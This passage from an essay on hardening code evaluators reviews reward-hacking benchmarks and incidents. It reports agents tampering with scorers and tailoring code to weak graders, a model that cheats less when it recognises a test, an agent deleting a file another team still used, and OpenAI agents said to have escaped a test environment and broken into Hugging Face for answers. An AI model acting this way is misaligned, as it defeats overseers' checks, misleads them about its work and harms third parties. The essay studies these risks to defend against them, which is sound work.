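An evaluator might not need such elaborate defences if the newest models hardly ever cheat. The best evidence for this objection comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Cawley (2026) covered it for TechRadar five days later in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

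*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test's definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

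| Model | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Gray Swan wrote the test and keeps the scenarios private, so developers can't train on them. The results are good evidence that some current models cheat much less than others. But the models with the highest rates cheat most of the time, and an evaluator of untrusted code usually can't choose which model wrote a submission.

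The average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. METR found a similar concentration with o3, which hacked every run of one task.

Cheating rates also vary with the test. AISI had models look for hidden strings in simulated computer systems, under explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so successive OpenAI models showed no clear improvement on this test. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. All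 13 are older than the leaders on Gray Swan's list, so their rates don't contradict its results.

Some of the improvement may depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested. When peralice added a line to one environment with a planted loophole, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line, but if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety benchmarks will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

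peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a real programming task with a flawed grader and raised the target score so that the model couldn't easily reach it honestly. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the grader measured, and tailored its code to the test set. peralice's impression is that the model exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the real change is in how it responds to obvious bait. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its conclusions very tentative. Still, a kernel evaluator with a loose tolerance or a faulty timer is much more like a weak grader than like obvious bait.

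A low hack rate offers less protection when a system makes many attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of being a hack, a search with 300 attempts has a 91% chance of producing at least one. If the evaluator accepts the hack's false speedup as the best result, the search selects that kernel.

Training raises a further concern, because the evaluator's verdicts shape how the next model behaves. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The same article reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity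 evaluation. If an evaluator computes its answers from a new secret seed, nobody can steal them in advance, but its host still needs strict network controls.
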